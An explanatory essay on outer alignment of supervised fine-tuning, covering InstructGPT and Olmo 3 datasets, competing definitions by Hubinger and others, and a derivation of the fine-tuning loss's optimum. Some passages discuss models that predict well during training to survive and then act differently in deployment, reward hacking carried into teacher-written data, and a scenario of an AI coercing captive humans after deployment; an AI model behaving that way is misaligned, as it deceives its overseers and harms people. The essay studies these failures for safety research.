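# Outer alignment when a model is trained to imitate a curated dataset

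## Fine-tuning on examples, and what it means for an objective to be aligned

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on example answers. Developers gather prompts, pair each one with an answer they regard as good, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Most chat assistants have gone through some version of this procedure, usually followed by other kinds of training. The objective is to imitate the examples. AI safety researchers call a training objective *outer aligned* if a model that satisfied it perfectly would behave as its designers want. Whether the fine-tuning objective is outer aligned depends on who wrote the examples, who selected them and which situations they cover.

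### From predicting text to answering prompts

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and large models have billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers start the parameters at random values and adjust them until the model predicts the next token well across a vast body of documents. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

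A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, and a continuation is often a poor answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing exercises. Web pages that contain one writing exercise often contain several, so the continuation was plausible, but it was useless to a user. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

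A fine-tuning dataset is a list of prompts, each paired with a recorded answer. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is a question about the capital of the US and the answer is "Washington, DC". In another, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the answer is advice to apologize politely, along with a draft. The person or other model that writes the answers is called the labeller.

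Each training step uses a small batch of these pairs. For each pair, the software feeds in the prompt and computes the probability that the model gives to each token of the recorded answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise these probabilities on average. Suppose that, after the question about the capital, the model gives "Washington" a probability of 40%, with the rest spread over "The", "New", a line break and thousands of other tokens. After the step, "Washington" might rise to 42%. The other tokens would then lose two percentage points in total, because probabilities sum to one.

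During this step, the model learns only from what the labeller wrote. It generates no answers of its own, and nothing grades it. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so adjusting them for one question also shifts its answers to questions no labeller has seen.

### InstructGPT: forty contractors and 12,725 prompts

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the example answers and compare model outputs. It chose them partly for sharing the researchers' judgement. In a screening test, the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, and scored the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7.

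The training set for fine-tuning held 12,725 prompts. Labellers had written 11,295 of them, because few customers of the original GPT-3 sent it anything that looked like an instruction. The other 1,430 came from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT. The total overstates the amount of independent writing, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked cases, and the researchers built multiple training examples from it by showing different cases each time. The answers to labellers' prompts were also short, with a median of 18 tokens.

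Labellers were asked to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. They followed written instructions that the researchers revised during the project, and could ask the researchers questions. When these goals conflicted, as when a user asked for something harmful, labellers producing training data put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A model that perfectly imitated the demonstrations would therefore have prioritised helpfulness, even though its designers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness.

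It is hard to tell how much this mattered within the dataset. Only 0.9% of the fine-tuning prompts were annotated as sensitive, so the conflict may rarely have come up. The share was 6.9% in the separate set of prompts used for comparing outputs, and most of those prompts came from customers.

Labellers who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and a second group, which produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarisation project had agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures measure agreement on choices between finished outputs. They don't directly measure how much the demonstrations varied, because two people who rank a pair of answers the same way may still write very different answers themselves.

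Of the nineteen labellers who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

Fine-tuning was the first of three stages. In the second, labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a *reward model* to predict their rankings. The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the model towards higher scores. The researchers also used reward-model scores, along with human ratings, to judge the first stage, rather than relying on how well the model imitated the demonstrations. Its imitation of held-out demonstrations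 began to get worse after a single pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because the scores and ratings kept improving.

### How developers build such datasets now

Current datasets are far larger, and models write most of the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one open recipe in detail. Its two "Think" models reason at length before they answer. The fine-tuning set for the smaller one has 2,268,468 examples, roughly 180 times as many as InstructGPT's.

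The institute took its prompts largely from existing collections: mathematics and coding problems, logs of people talking to chatbots, requests with checkable constraints, and safety tests. Two models released by Chinese companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. *Olmo 3* names one of them as the writer for categories totaling about 2.05 million examples, or nine in ten. Many of the problems appear more than once, and the largest block of mathematics data includes 16 different solutions to each problem.

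Curation means choosing, filtering, editing and weighting examples before training, and it involves much of the human judgement in the recipe. The institute discarded code that failed automatic tests written by another model, GPT-4.1, and answers that broke a constraint stated in the prompt. It removed incomplete or repetitive reasoning, as well as mentions of other AI developers. It also removed reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values", a rule about content rather than quality.

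To choose the proportions, the institute trained trial models on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category at a time, and compared their benchmark scores. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised the score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0. Someone had to decide how to weigh instruction following against coding, and that decision became part of what the final model imitates.

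In some of the training data for the institute's "Instruct" models, which answer without long reasoning, models wrote both sides of the exchange. In about 200,000 examples of using software tools, OpenAI's models made up the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's reply. A model that writes such data determines which situations the training covers as well as how to respond to them.

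Fine-tuning operates only on the examples, so a written principle changes the objective only if it changes the examples, for instance by leading a labeller to write a different answer or a curator to drop one. This applies both to OpenAI's instructions to its contractors and to the Allen Institute's filters, which are narrower rules. Someone judging a dataset should therefore compare the stated principles with the examples, as the reversed priorities at OpenAI illustrate.

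The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning has also begun to blur. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for turning ordinary documents into billions of instruction-and-answer pairs, using about 18 million templates based on real user queries. A model pretrained from scratch on those pairs alone gave better free-form answers than one pretrained in the standard way on the same number of tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) included instruction-following and answer formats in a synthetic pretraining corpus. Two comparison models trained on ordinary text could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they were fine-tuned separately, and even then they trailed the model trained on the synthetic corpus by 11 to 17 points. When developers train this way, all the training data consists of curated examples, so whether those examples define a good target matters for everything the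 model learns.

### Is the target right?

Outer alignment concerns only the training objective. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, supposes that training produced a model that was trying to optimise the given objective, and asks whether we would like that model. Whether training achieves the objective is a separate question. It includes what Hubinger calls inner alignment, which is whether the trained model is trying to accomplish the objective or has picked up some other aim that happened to do well in training. Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new inputs, since a model can match every answer in the dataset and still respond badly to a prompt unlike any in it. Any of these problems can cause a deployed model to give a bad answer, and the remedies differ. Better examples fix a bad objective but may not help a model that failed to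 learn from the examples it had.

An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows why the distinction is useful. The developers took a partly trained model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks and fine-tuned it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that averaged 83.2. The fine-tuned model's average fell to 64.5. The developers conjecture that the new answers were weaker than those the model had already trained on. Even if they are right, a perfect copy of Qwen3 32B would have scored 83.2, so the target was better than the starting model on these benchmarks. Either training stopped well short of a copy, or what the model learned did not carry over to the benchmark questions.

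Imitation appeals to people who worry about outer alignment largely because rewards can go wrong. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including the scorer's mistakes. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to favour hedging. Fine-tuning on fixed examples leaves no scorer to exploit, because the objective rewards only matching the labeller's answer, not producing one that looks better.

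This protection covers the model being trained but not the model that writes its training answers, which can bring the faults of its own reward into the data. DeepSeek R1, for example, was trained with reinforcement learning, and any trick it learned from its reward can appear in the answers it writes for other models. Automatic filters have a similar effect because they keep any answer that passes their test.

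The other attraction of imitation is that its target can be described. Hubinger points out that when agents learn by reward in a complex environment, it is hard to work out which behaviour would win in the long run. An agent might follow instructions only because doing so helps it acquire resources. With imitation, the analysis can start from what the model imitates. Hubinger considers imitative amplification, in which a model learns to copy a person who can consult the model while answering. In his account, whether this scheme is outer aligned depends largely on the people involved and the policy they follow. Outsiders can investigate both, and they can also inspect a fine-tuning dataset's examples, labelling instructions and filters if the developer publishes them.

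To call such an objective aligned, one still has to identify, among other things, its optimum, the model or set of models that achieves the lowest possible loss. "Copy the labeller" doesn't fully specify that optimum when labellers disagree or when the same problem has 16 different solutions.

That optimum also depends on which inputs it is defined over. Hubinger's conclusions about imitative amplification apply to a model that predicts perfectly on all possible inputs, given unlimited data, model size and training time. He notes that an infinite training distribution is impossible in practice. InstructGPT's fine-tuning set covered 12,725 prompts, and the loss on those prompts does not directly constrain the model's answers to any others.

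## Choosing a definition: which data must the optimal model get right?

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a training objective as a loss function plus a data distribution. The loss function scores an answer, and the distribution sets how much each situation counts towards the total loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss function is nearly always the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer, so fine-tuning objectives differ mostly in their data. Asking whether "the optimal model" would behave well therefore requires deciding which data it has to be optimal on. Alignment researchers disagree about this, and training on the same dataset can count as outer aligned under one definition but not another.

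### Every optimal model must be trying

In January 2020, Hubinger proposed calling a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if every model with the lowest loss any model could achieve is at least trying to do what we want.

The word "every" makes the definition demanding. If two models tie for the lowest loss and one is hostile, the objective fails the definition, however unlikely training is to find the hostile one. One critic concluded that no objective could meet it, because for any optimal model there is another with the same outputs that also hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that a model's outputs should include every channel through which it affects the world. But recorded answers specify only text, so someone judging a fine-tuning dataset has to either assume that text is the model's only channel or leave other channels out of the judgment.

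The word "trying" makes the definition lenient. A reader asked why the definition includes it, since a literally optimal model should succeed as well as try. Hubinger answered that even a perfect imitator of people would make harmless mistakes, and he still wanted to call it aligned. If a conscientious labeller misremembers a date, a perfect imitator will get the date wrong too, but the objective can still be outer aligned under this definition.

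Hubinger defines outer alignment at the optimum, even though no training run reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it hard. A loss function that correlates with good behaviour at today's level of capability may stop doing so as training improves. If the correlation is known to hold at the optimum, it can't break down at that extreme, although it may still fail on the way there.

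An example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua shows how imitation can fail before the model reaches the optimum. A self-driving system learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift a little left or right, and the model lowers its loss by predicting this harmless variation more accurately. Rare hazards hardly affect the average loss. Suppose one recorded example in 100,000 contains an obstacle, human drivers always steer round it, and the model gives hitting it a probability of 50%. The extra loss on that example is ln 2, or about 0.69, which adds roughly 0.000007 to the average. An improvement of 0.001 on ordinary roads is more than a hundred times larger, so a model that drives into obstacles half the time can have a lower average loss than one that always avoids them.

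If the class of possible models includes every function, an optimal imitator must match the labeller on every prompt with nonzero weight, however small that weight is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that even the model with the lowest loss may fail in situations that the distribution gives too little weight. Their warning applies to a limited class of models, in which improving accuracy in one situation can reduce accuracy in another. If a situation has zero weight, the loss doesn't constrain the model's behaviour there, whatever the class.

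### Infinite data, but from which distribution?

In November 2020 Hubinger restated the definition to say that an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are *intent aligned*. Roughly, he means that a model perfectly pursuing its apparent goal would take no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous.

"Infinite data" could be read as more of the same data. When a reader asked which distribution it came from, Hubinger added a footnote saying he wanted the model to "always have optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked whether he meant all the data the model *could* encounter, since otherwise a model that had memorised a finite list of answers would pass. Hubinger replied that he meant only the inputs the model is actually given at any point,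 including in deployment.

John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, raised a related objection. Even with unlimited training samples, the training distribution can differ from the deployment distribution, so a model could behave badly on an input that is rare in training but common in use. He suggested evaluating the optimum on the deployment distribution. Hubinger replied that by "infinite data" he had meant all training and deployment data. He added that the choice of distribution shouldn't matter for supervised learning, because he required the lowest loss on each input rather than on average.

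Wentworth and Hubinger still classify some failures differently. For example, a model could perfectly fit a dataset of careful answers about medicines in which every patient is an adult, then tell a parent to give a toddler the adult dose. Wentworth would call this a failure of outer alignment, since training succeeded but the data were unsuitable for the task. Hubinger would say the objective was sound, since an optimal model would have answered the parent as the labeller would have, and that what the model learned failed to generalize.

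Hubinger's position is consistent, but it is awkward for someone judging a dataset. Taken literally, it implies that a dataset with one example could be outer aligned, provided its labeller would have answered everything else well, because outer alignment depends on the labeller and not on which prompts the dataset contains. Another participant in the discussion preferred to ask only whether an objective encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, partly because that is easier to check. Hubinger conceded that deployment "gets tricky" because a reward function written for training may not be well defined over the whole world, and the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down. For imitation, the equivalent problem is a prompt that no labeller ever answered.

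### No room to act against us

A model that must have the lowest possible loss on every input it meets has very little freedom. Lukas Finnveden, in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, uses this to challenge Hubinger's own conclusion that schemes relying on prediction are probably not outer aligned. Hubinger's view was that ideal prediction amounts to Bayesian inference from a *universal prior*, which starts with every computer program that might have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. This prior may be malign, meaning that some of those programs describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants who could predict accurately for a time and then give false predictions for their own ends.

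Yet Hubinger thought imitative amplification, which relies on copying a person, was probably outer aligned. Finnveden points out that these verdicts conflict. Imitating someone means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so any fault inherent in prediction is also a fault in imitation.

Finnveden concludes that neither is misaligned at the optimum. Different priors make different predictions, and anyone who uses predictions to gain power must at some point make a worse one, so the predictor that does best on everything it encounters can't be doing this. His example is a model that answers every science question correctly, where any change to its answers would make one of them wrong. The same is true of a model whose probabilities match the labeller's on every prompt.

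The danger comes from a model that is optimal only on the data developers can check. It may predict the training and validation examples well in order to survive, then behave differently in deployment. Finnveden therefore classifies malign priors as an inner alignment problem, alongside the worry that training will produce a model with aims of its own. Correcting the examples in a dataset would not remove the problem, because the model would match the corrected examples too.

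The argument assumes that a model cannot gain by giving a bad answer now to get easier questions later. Finnveden ensures this by requiring the model to predict correctly each time, rather than to minimize its total loss over its whole history. He believes supervised training selects for getting each prediction right. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tentatively agreed for ordinary gradient descent, but not for cases where developers also run an outer loop that tunes the training settings.

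A prediction can also change the fact it predicts, and Finnveden accepts that objectives that allow this may be misaligned even at the optimum. A fixed fine-tuning set avoids this problem because its answers exist before training starts, but the problem can return if developers keep gathering new answers from people the model has already influenced.

This shows only that an optimal imitator adds no scheme of its own to the labeller's answers, which may themselves be bad. Shah raised the case of an image classifier whose training labels swap dogs and cats, or call humans gorillas. He argued that if the objective still counts as outer aligned, the concept is close to meaningless, and that if it doesn't, the original labels fail too, since someone could always improve the categories. Finnveden would call the mislabelled classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the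 view that alignment doesn't apply to it at all. His answer works for accidental errors but less well for a chat assistant whose labellers regularly tell users what they want to hear, because a perfect copy of them would aim at something its designers never wanted.

### Where the right answers come from

"Optimal on every input" presupposes that every input has a correct answer, and Finnveden observes that this depends on where the labels come from. In chess, code can check who won. For a system that predicts what a camera will record, the later recording provides the answer. The correct answer is harder to define for ordinary pretraining text, because there is no isolated labeller whose response could serve as the standard. To continue "Hi I'm Lukas and…", GPT-3 has to infer what sort of person would write those words and what that implies about the world.

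Imitating a labeller falls between these cases. A person produces an output for each input during training, but nobody consults that person afterwards. Finnveden suggests defining the correct answer as whatever the labeller would have written if given the input. Since labellers vary, this answer has to be a probability distribution. To specify the hypothetical, one can change only the prompt and hold the rest of the world fixed.

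Real fine-tuning datasets only partly match Finnveden's description. OpenAI's contractors matched it when they answered customers' prompts, but they wrote most of the prompts themselves, and someone who writes both a question and its answer will tend to choose questions they can answer. Those examples are weaker evidence of what the same person would write when given a difficult question. The dataset also has no answers to the unclear prompts that contractors skipped.

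It is easier to investigate what answer the dataset would have contained for a new prompt when a model wrote the answers, as with most of *Olmo 3*'s reasoning data. A developer can run the same model on the new prompt, but must also apply the filters, which may reject every answer and leave the prompt with no target.

### Judging the data directly

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, treats outer alignment as a matter of data quality. He considers it solved if the training data correctly favour aligned over unaligned behaviour. His more exact version, for reinforcement learning, requires some aligned policy to earn a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. The equivalent for imitation is that some aligned model has a lower expected loss than every unaligned model.

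One reader objected that outer alignment is no more a data quality problem than a cosmic ray problem, since the right cosmic rays hitting a processor would also produce an aligned model. The objection is fair insofar as "get good enough data" doesn't explain how to get it. Hilton replied that, under a sufficiently general objective, outer alignment and high enough data quality are the same thing by definition. His framing suits imitation well, because a developer who has committed to the usual fine-tuning loss can change little except the data.

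Hilton distinguishes between errors people make because an answer is too hard to evaluate and mundane errors, such as carelessness or deliberate sabotage by a labeller. The first kind worries researchers more, because such errors can encourage deception and get worse as models improve. He thinks mundane errors could still be catastrophic, and that the defence against them depends on the dataset's size. People can check every item in a small dataset, but a large one requires delegation and quality control. At a minute per example, one person could read InstructGPT's fine-tuning set in about 212 hours. The set for *Olmo 3*'s smaller Think model would take nearly 19 working years of 2,000 hours each.

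Hubinger now uses "outer alignment" to mean the problem of overseeing systems smarter than oneself, where nobody can obtain the true answer to check against (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). He judged in November 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. His newer usage is relevant to curators who must approve answers written by a model more capable than they are, but it doesn't settle which prompts an optimal model has to get right.

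A dataset can also be at fault because it is unrepresentative, even if all its answers are flawless, as could be true of the medicine dataset with no children in it. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that alignment research concentrates on algorithms and loss functions and underestimates the importance of data. They ask for data that is more representative as well as better in quality.

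Shah offers a simpler test based on the data developers actually used. If the feedback on that data was bad, the failure is one of outer alignment. If the feedback was good but the model still behaved badly elsewhere, the failure is one of inner alignment. In fine-tuning, the feedback on a prompt is the recorded answer, so the test is whether the dataset contains answers the designers would not want. The test doesn't require guessing what a labeller would have written for a prompt outside the dataset, since such hypothetical answers have no effect on training.

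The test still depends on whether "good" means any good output or only a good output produced for good reasons. The stricter standard matters for datasets such as *Olmo 3*'s, where the examples include written reasoning, because a correct final answer may follow from an argument the developers would not want a model to learn.

Shah advises against sorting failures into outer and inner. He described two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, an AI learns to write changes to software, and programmers correctly approve the useful ones. After deployment, it forces captive humans to spend their days approving useless changes. The second scenario adds only that the AI was already planning this during training and wrote useful code as cover. Most of the researchers called the first scenario an outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner failure, even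 though both describe the same events. Real failures often involve both a few bad examples and poor generalisation, and there is no rule for how many bad examples make a failure "outer". Shah would rather talk about feedback quality and the data distribution.

His advice is sound for diagnosing a model that has already gone wrong. Someone assessing a dataset before training has a narrower task and can still use the term "outer aligned" if they state which inputs it covers.

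### Three readings

Zeng and colleagues write the fine-tuning loss as an average over prompts and answers:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi^{E}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x; \theta)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt drawn from the distribution ρ, y is an answer drawn from the labeller's distribution π^E for that prompt, and π(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that answer. This formula is the population loss. Developers work with the sample loss, which replaces the expectation with an average over the recorded pairs. Neither formula includes the prompts that users will send later. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) gives those prompts a separate distribution that shifts over time, and notes that ordinary fine-tuning assumes the recorded answers are faithful substitutes for ideal ones.

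Whether InstructGPT's fine-tuning dataset passes can depend on whether we judge the recorded examples or the distribution they were drawn from. About 115 of the prompts were sensitive. Someone judging only the recorded examples could read the answers to those prompts and pass the dataset if the contractors happened to handle them well. Someone judging the distribution would also consider the instruction to put helpfulness first. If contractors following it would have helped with harmful requests that the collection process could have supplied, the dataset fails even if no such answer was recorded.

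Deployment adds prompts that the collection process might never produce. Hubinger uses the answers the labeller would have given to these prompts, so on his account their absence from the dataset is not in itself a failure. The widest reading in the table is stricter because it depends on what the dataset itself determines. If the dataset doesn't determine the answer to a prompt, some model that fits the data perfectly may answer it badly.

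Under each of the two narrower readings, an optimal model should be judged only on the prompts that reading covers. Otherwise every dataset would fail, since a model can match all the covered answers and do anything elsewhere. Isolated honest mistakes don't count as failures in any row. An "unwanted" answer is one that a model trying to do what the designers want would not aim to give.

| Reading | What the optimal model must match | What counts as a failure of the dataset |
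|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | The recorded answers to the prompts in the dataset | The dataset contains unwanted answers |
| Training distribution | The labellers' distribution, after curation, on every prompt the collection process could supply | The process would produce unwanted answers to some of those prompts, even if none was recorded |
| Every input met in deployment | The target answer to each prompt the model actually receives in use | For some prompt, the target answer is unwanted, or the dataset does not settle what the target is |

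## Working out the optimum of the fine-tuning loss

Under all three readings, we judge a dataset by what an optimal model would do. For the usual fine-tuning loss, a short calculation shows that an optimal model produces each answer, including the bad ones, exactly as often as the labellers do.

### Splitting the loss

Take the population loss for a single prompt x, where π^E is again the labellers' distribution, after any curation, and π is the model's. Multiplying and dividing by π^E inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

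$$-\sum_y \pi^E(y|x)\log \pi(y|x;\theta) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi^E(y|x)\log \pi^E(y|x)}_{\text{labellers' entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y \pi^E(y|x)\log\frac{\pi^E(y|x)}{\pi(y|x;\theta)}}_{\text{KL(labellers} \,\|\, \text{model)}}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the labellers are. It is zero if they always write the same answer, and training can't change it because it doesn't depend on θ. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the labellers'. Both are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Fan (2026) splits the loss the same way in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* and concludes that minimising the loss means minimising the KL term alone.

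That term is never negative. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, the average of log(π/π^E) over the labellers' answers is at most the average of π/π^E − 1, which is at most zero. The term is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The full loss averages over prompts, so each prompt contributes a KL term weighted by its probability in training. The loss is lowest only when all these weighted terms are zero. At the population optimum, the model therefore matches the labellers' distribution on every prompt with positive training probability. Many models reach this optimum, because the loss doesn't depend on their answers to other prompts.

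The result still holds when a model produces answers token by token. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses an exact chain rule, under which the KL divergence between two distributions of whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the partial answers that labellers write. A model that matches the labellers' next-token distribution after each of those partial answers therefore also matches their distribution of complete answers.

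### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Of the labellers, 70% recommend a plunger (answer A) and 25% a drain snake (B). The other 5% recommend mixing bleach with an acid cleaner, which releases chlorine gas (C). The labellers' entropy is

$$-0.70\ln 0.70 - 0.25\ln 0.25 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.746 \text{ nats,}$$

and no model can have a lower expected loss on this prompt. The table compares some models that try.

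| Model | A | B | C | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labellers | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.746 |
| Gives C half as often | 71.8% | 25.7% | 2.5% | 0.756 |
| Gives C twice as often | 66.3% | 23.7% | 10% | 0.763 |
| Gives C once in 1,000 answers | 73.6% | 26.3% | 0.1% | 0.894 |
| Never gives C | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% | infinite |

The second model is safer than the labellers, and its loss is 0.010 nats higher. Predicting A and B more confidently lowers its average loss a little, but the 5% of examples that contain C raise it by more. A model that gives C 8.7% of the time would have about the same loss as this one.

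The last row is infinite because the model gives zero probability to something the labellers sometimes write. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for any group of answers that labellers use shrinks to zero. A language model gives every token some positive probability, so a real loss stays finite. It also rises slowly, and would be about 1.24 nats if the model answered C one time in a million.

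Individual training steps produce this balance. As Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, the target for a single example puts 100% on the recorded token and nothing on any other. Before computing probabilities, the model assigns each token a raw score, and the gradient for that score is the model's probability minus the target. If A, B and C are single tokens, then for the model that gives C 2.5% of the time, each example of A or B pushes C's score down with strength 0.025, and each example of C pushes it up with strength 0.975. Over 100 typical examples, the downward pushes total about 2.4 and the upward pushes about 4.9, so C becomes more likely. The pushes cancel only when the model gives C 5% of the time.

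The minimum loss also doesn't measure whether the answers are good. If every labeller recommended the toxic mixture, the entropy would be zero, and a model that always recommended it would achieve the minimum loss of zero.

### What the result assumes

The derivation uses the population loss, which in effect assumes unlimited examples. With one recorded answer per prompt, the sample loss is lowest for a model that always repeats that answer. Xu and colleagues prove bounds in which the error due to limited data grows in proportion to the answer's length and shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, so answers twice as long need roughly twice as many examples for the same guarantee.

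The model must also be able to represent the labellers' distribution. If it can't, the optimum is whichever available model has the lowest average KL divergence from the labellers, and the direction of that divergence matters. *DRIFT* (2026) includes a proof that KL(labellers‖model) and KL(model‖labellers) have the same minimiser when an exact match is possible, but the two behave very differently away from that match. The model that never gives C has an infinite KL(labellers‖model), the direction fine-tuning uses, but a KL(model‖labellers) of only 0.051 nats. A limited model trained with the usual loss therefore tends to spread its probability over everything the labellers do. Zeng and colleagues note that the reverse direction can suit developers who want to copy some aspects of the examples and discard others, though it requires the model to generate answers during training.

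Finally, training must find the exact minimum. Zeng and colleagues say this is impossible when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks. They know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance.

An experiment in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) gives some idea of how close real training comes to the optimum. The researchers asked 12 models for single random numbers from stated probability distributions, so the correct distribution of answers was known. In one version, they fine-tuned the models with the ordinary loss on numbers sampled from the stated distributions, drawing 32 per prompt over the whole run. They then tested the models on new kinds of distribution and new settings of familiar ones. A measure of the distance between the models' numbers and the target fell by a median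 factor of two to four. The remaining gap combines imperfect fitting with imperfect generalisation, since the test prompts were new. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters.

### Important and trivial errors

The loss formula contains only probabilities, so it doesn't measure the consequences of an answer. In the drain example, a model could recommend C 5% of the time, as the labellers did, but the plunger 75.7% and the snake 19.3%. Its loss would be about 0.756 nats, the same as for the model that halved the toxic advice. Halving the toxic advice would prevent half the poisonings, while recommending the plunger more often and the snake less would hardly affect users.

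Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that fine-tuning on human summaries doesn't target quality, partly because the objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. The objective also encourages a model to put probability on every human example, including poor ones.

The same applies to truth. One experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on mixtures of true text and text that was false in a consistent way. The models preferred the false version in 52.8% of test pairs when half the text was false, 72.2% when 60% was, and 90.4% when 80% was. When the errors were random, the models preferred the true version in 59.9% of pairs even with nine false texts for every true one. Random errors are spread over many alternatives, so the true version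 can be more common than any particular false one. The paper therefore cautions against treating the random-error result as evidence of a preference for truth.

### What weights change

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every recorded token the same weight in the loss, as *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) notes. Developers can instead give some examples more weight than others. The effect depends on whether the weights differ between prompts or between answers to the same prompt.

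Suppose a developer counts every medical prompt ten times. This multiplies the KL terms for those prompts by ten, but they are still zero at the labellers' distribution, so the population optimum doesn't move. If the model can't avoid making errors, the weights influence which prompts it makes them on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data, where changing the weights usually changes the line. A large neural network can often fit all its training data, so they argue that any effect of the weights must come from the course of training. They observed that this effect faded as training continued, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theory of why. These results concern classifiers that can separate their training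 examples perfectly, so they don't cover prompts on which labellers give competing answers.

There, weights do change the optimum. If w(y) is the weight on answer y, the same derivation gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi^E(y|x)\,w(y).$$

Halving the weight of examples of C lowers its share at the optimum from 5% to about 2.6%. Filtering them out is the same as giving them zero weight, which lowers the share to zero. Either way, someone has to recognise that C is harmful before choosing the weight.

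Some versions of the loss also weight answers in a way that is easy to miss, by dividing each answer's total by its number of tokens. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) points out that training may then push a model away from the source of the answers even when the model already matches it. Suppose A and B are each 100 tokens long and C is 20. Dividing by length gives C five times the weight of A or B, and its share at the optimum rises from 5% to about 21%.

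Another approach weights each token by the probability that a fixed model gives it. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that the optimum is then proportional to the product of the dataset's distribution and the fixed model's. They warn that an inaccurate model can distort the target. If the fixed model gave C 60% and the other answers 20% each, C's share at the optimum would be nearly 14%.

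Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method Hu and colleagues analyse, uses the probabilities of the model being trained, so the target shifts as the model learns. If each round reached its own optimum, every round would multiply the model's probabilities by the labellers' again. Starting from equal probabilities, the model would give A 95.6% of the time after three rounds and C about 0.04%, and eventually it would give only A. The toxic advice disappears because it is rare, and if most labellers had recommended it, the model would eventually recommend nothing else.

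### Maximising a score instead

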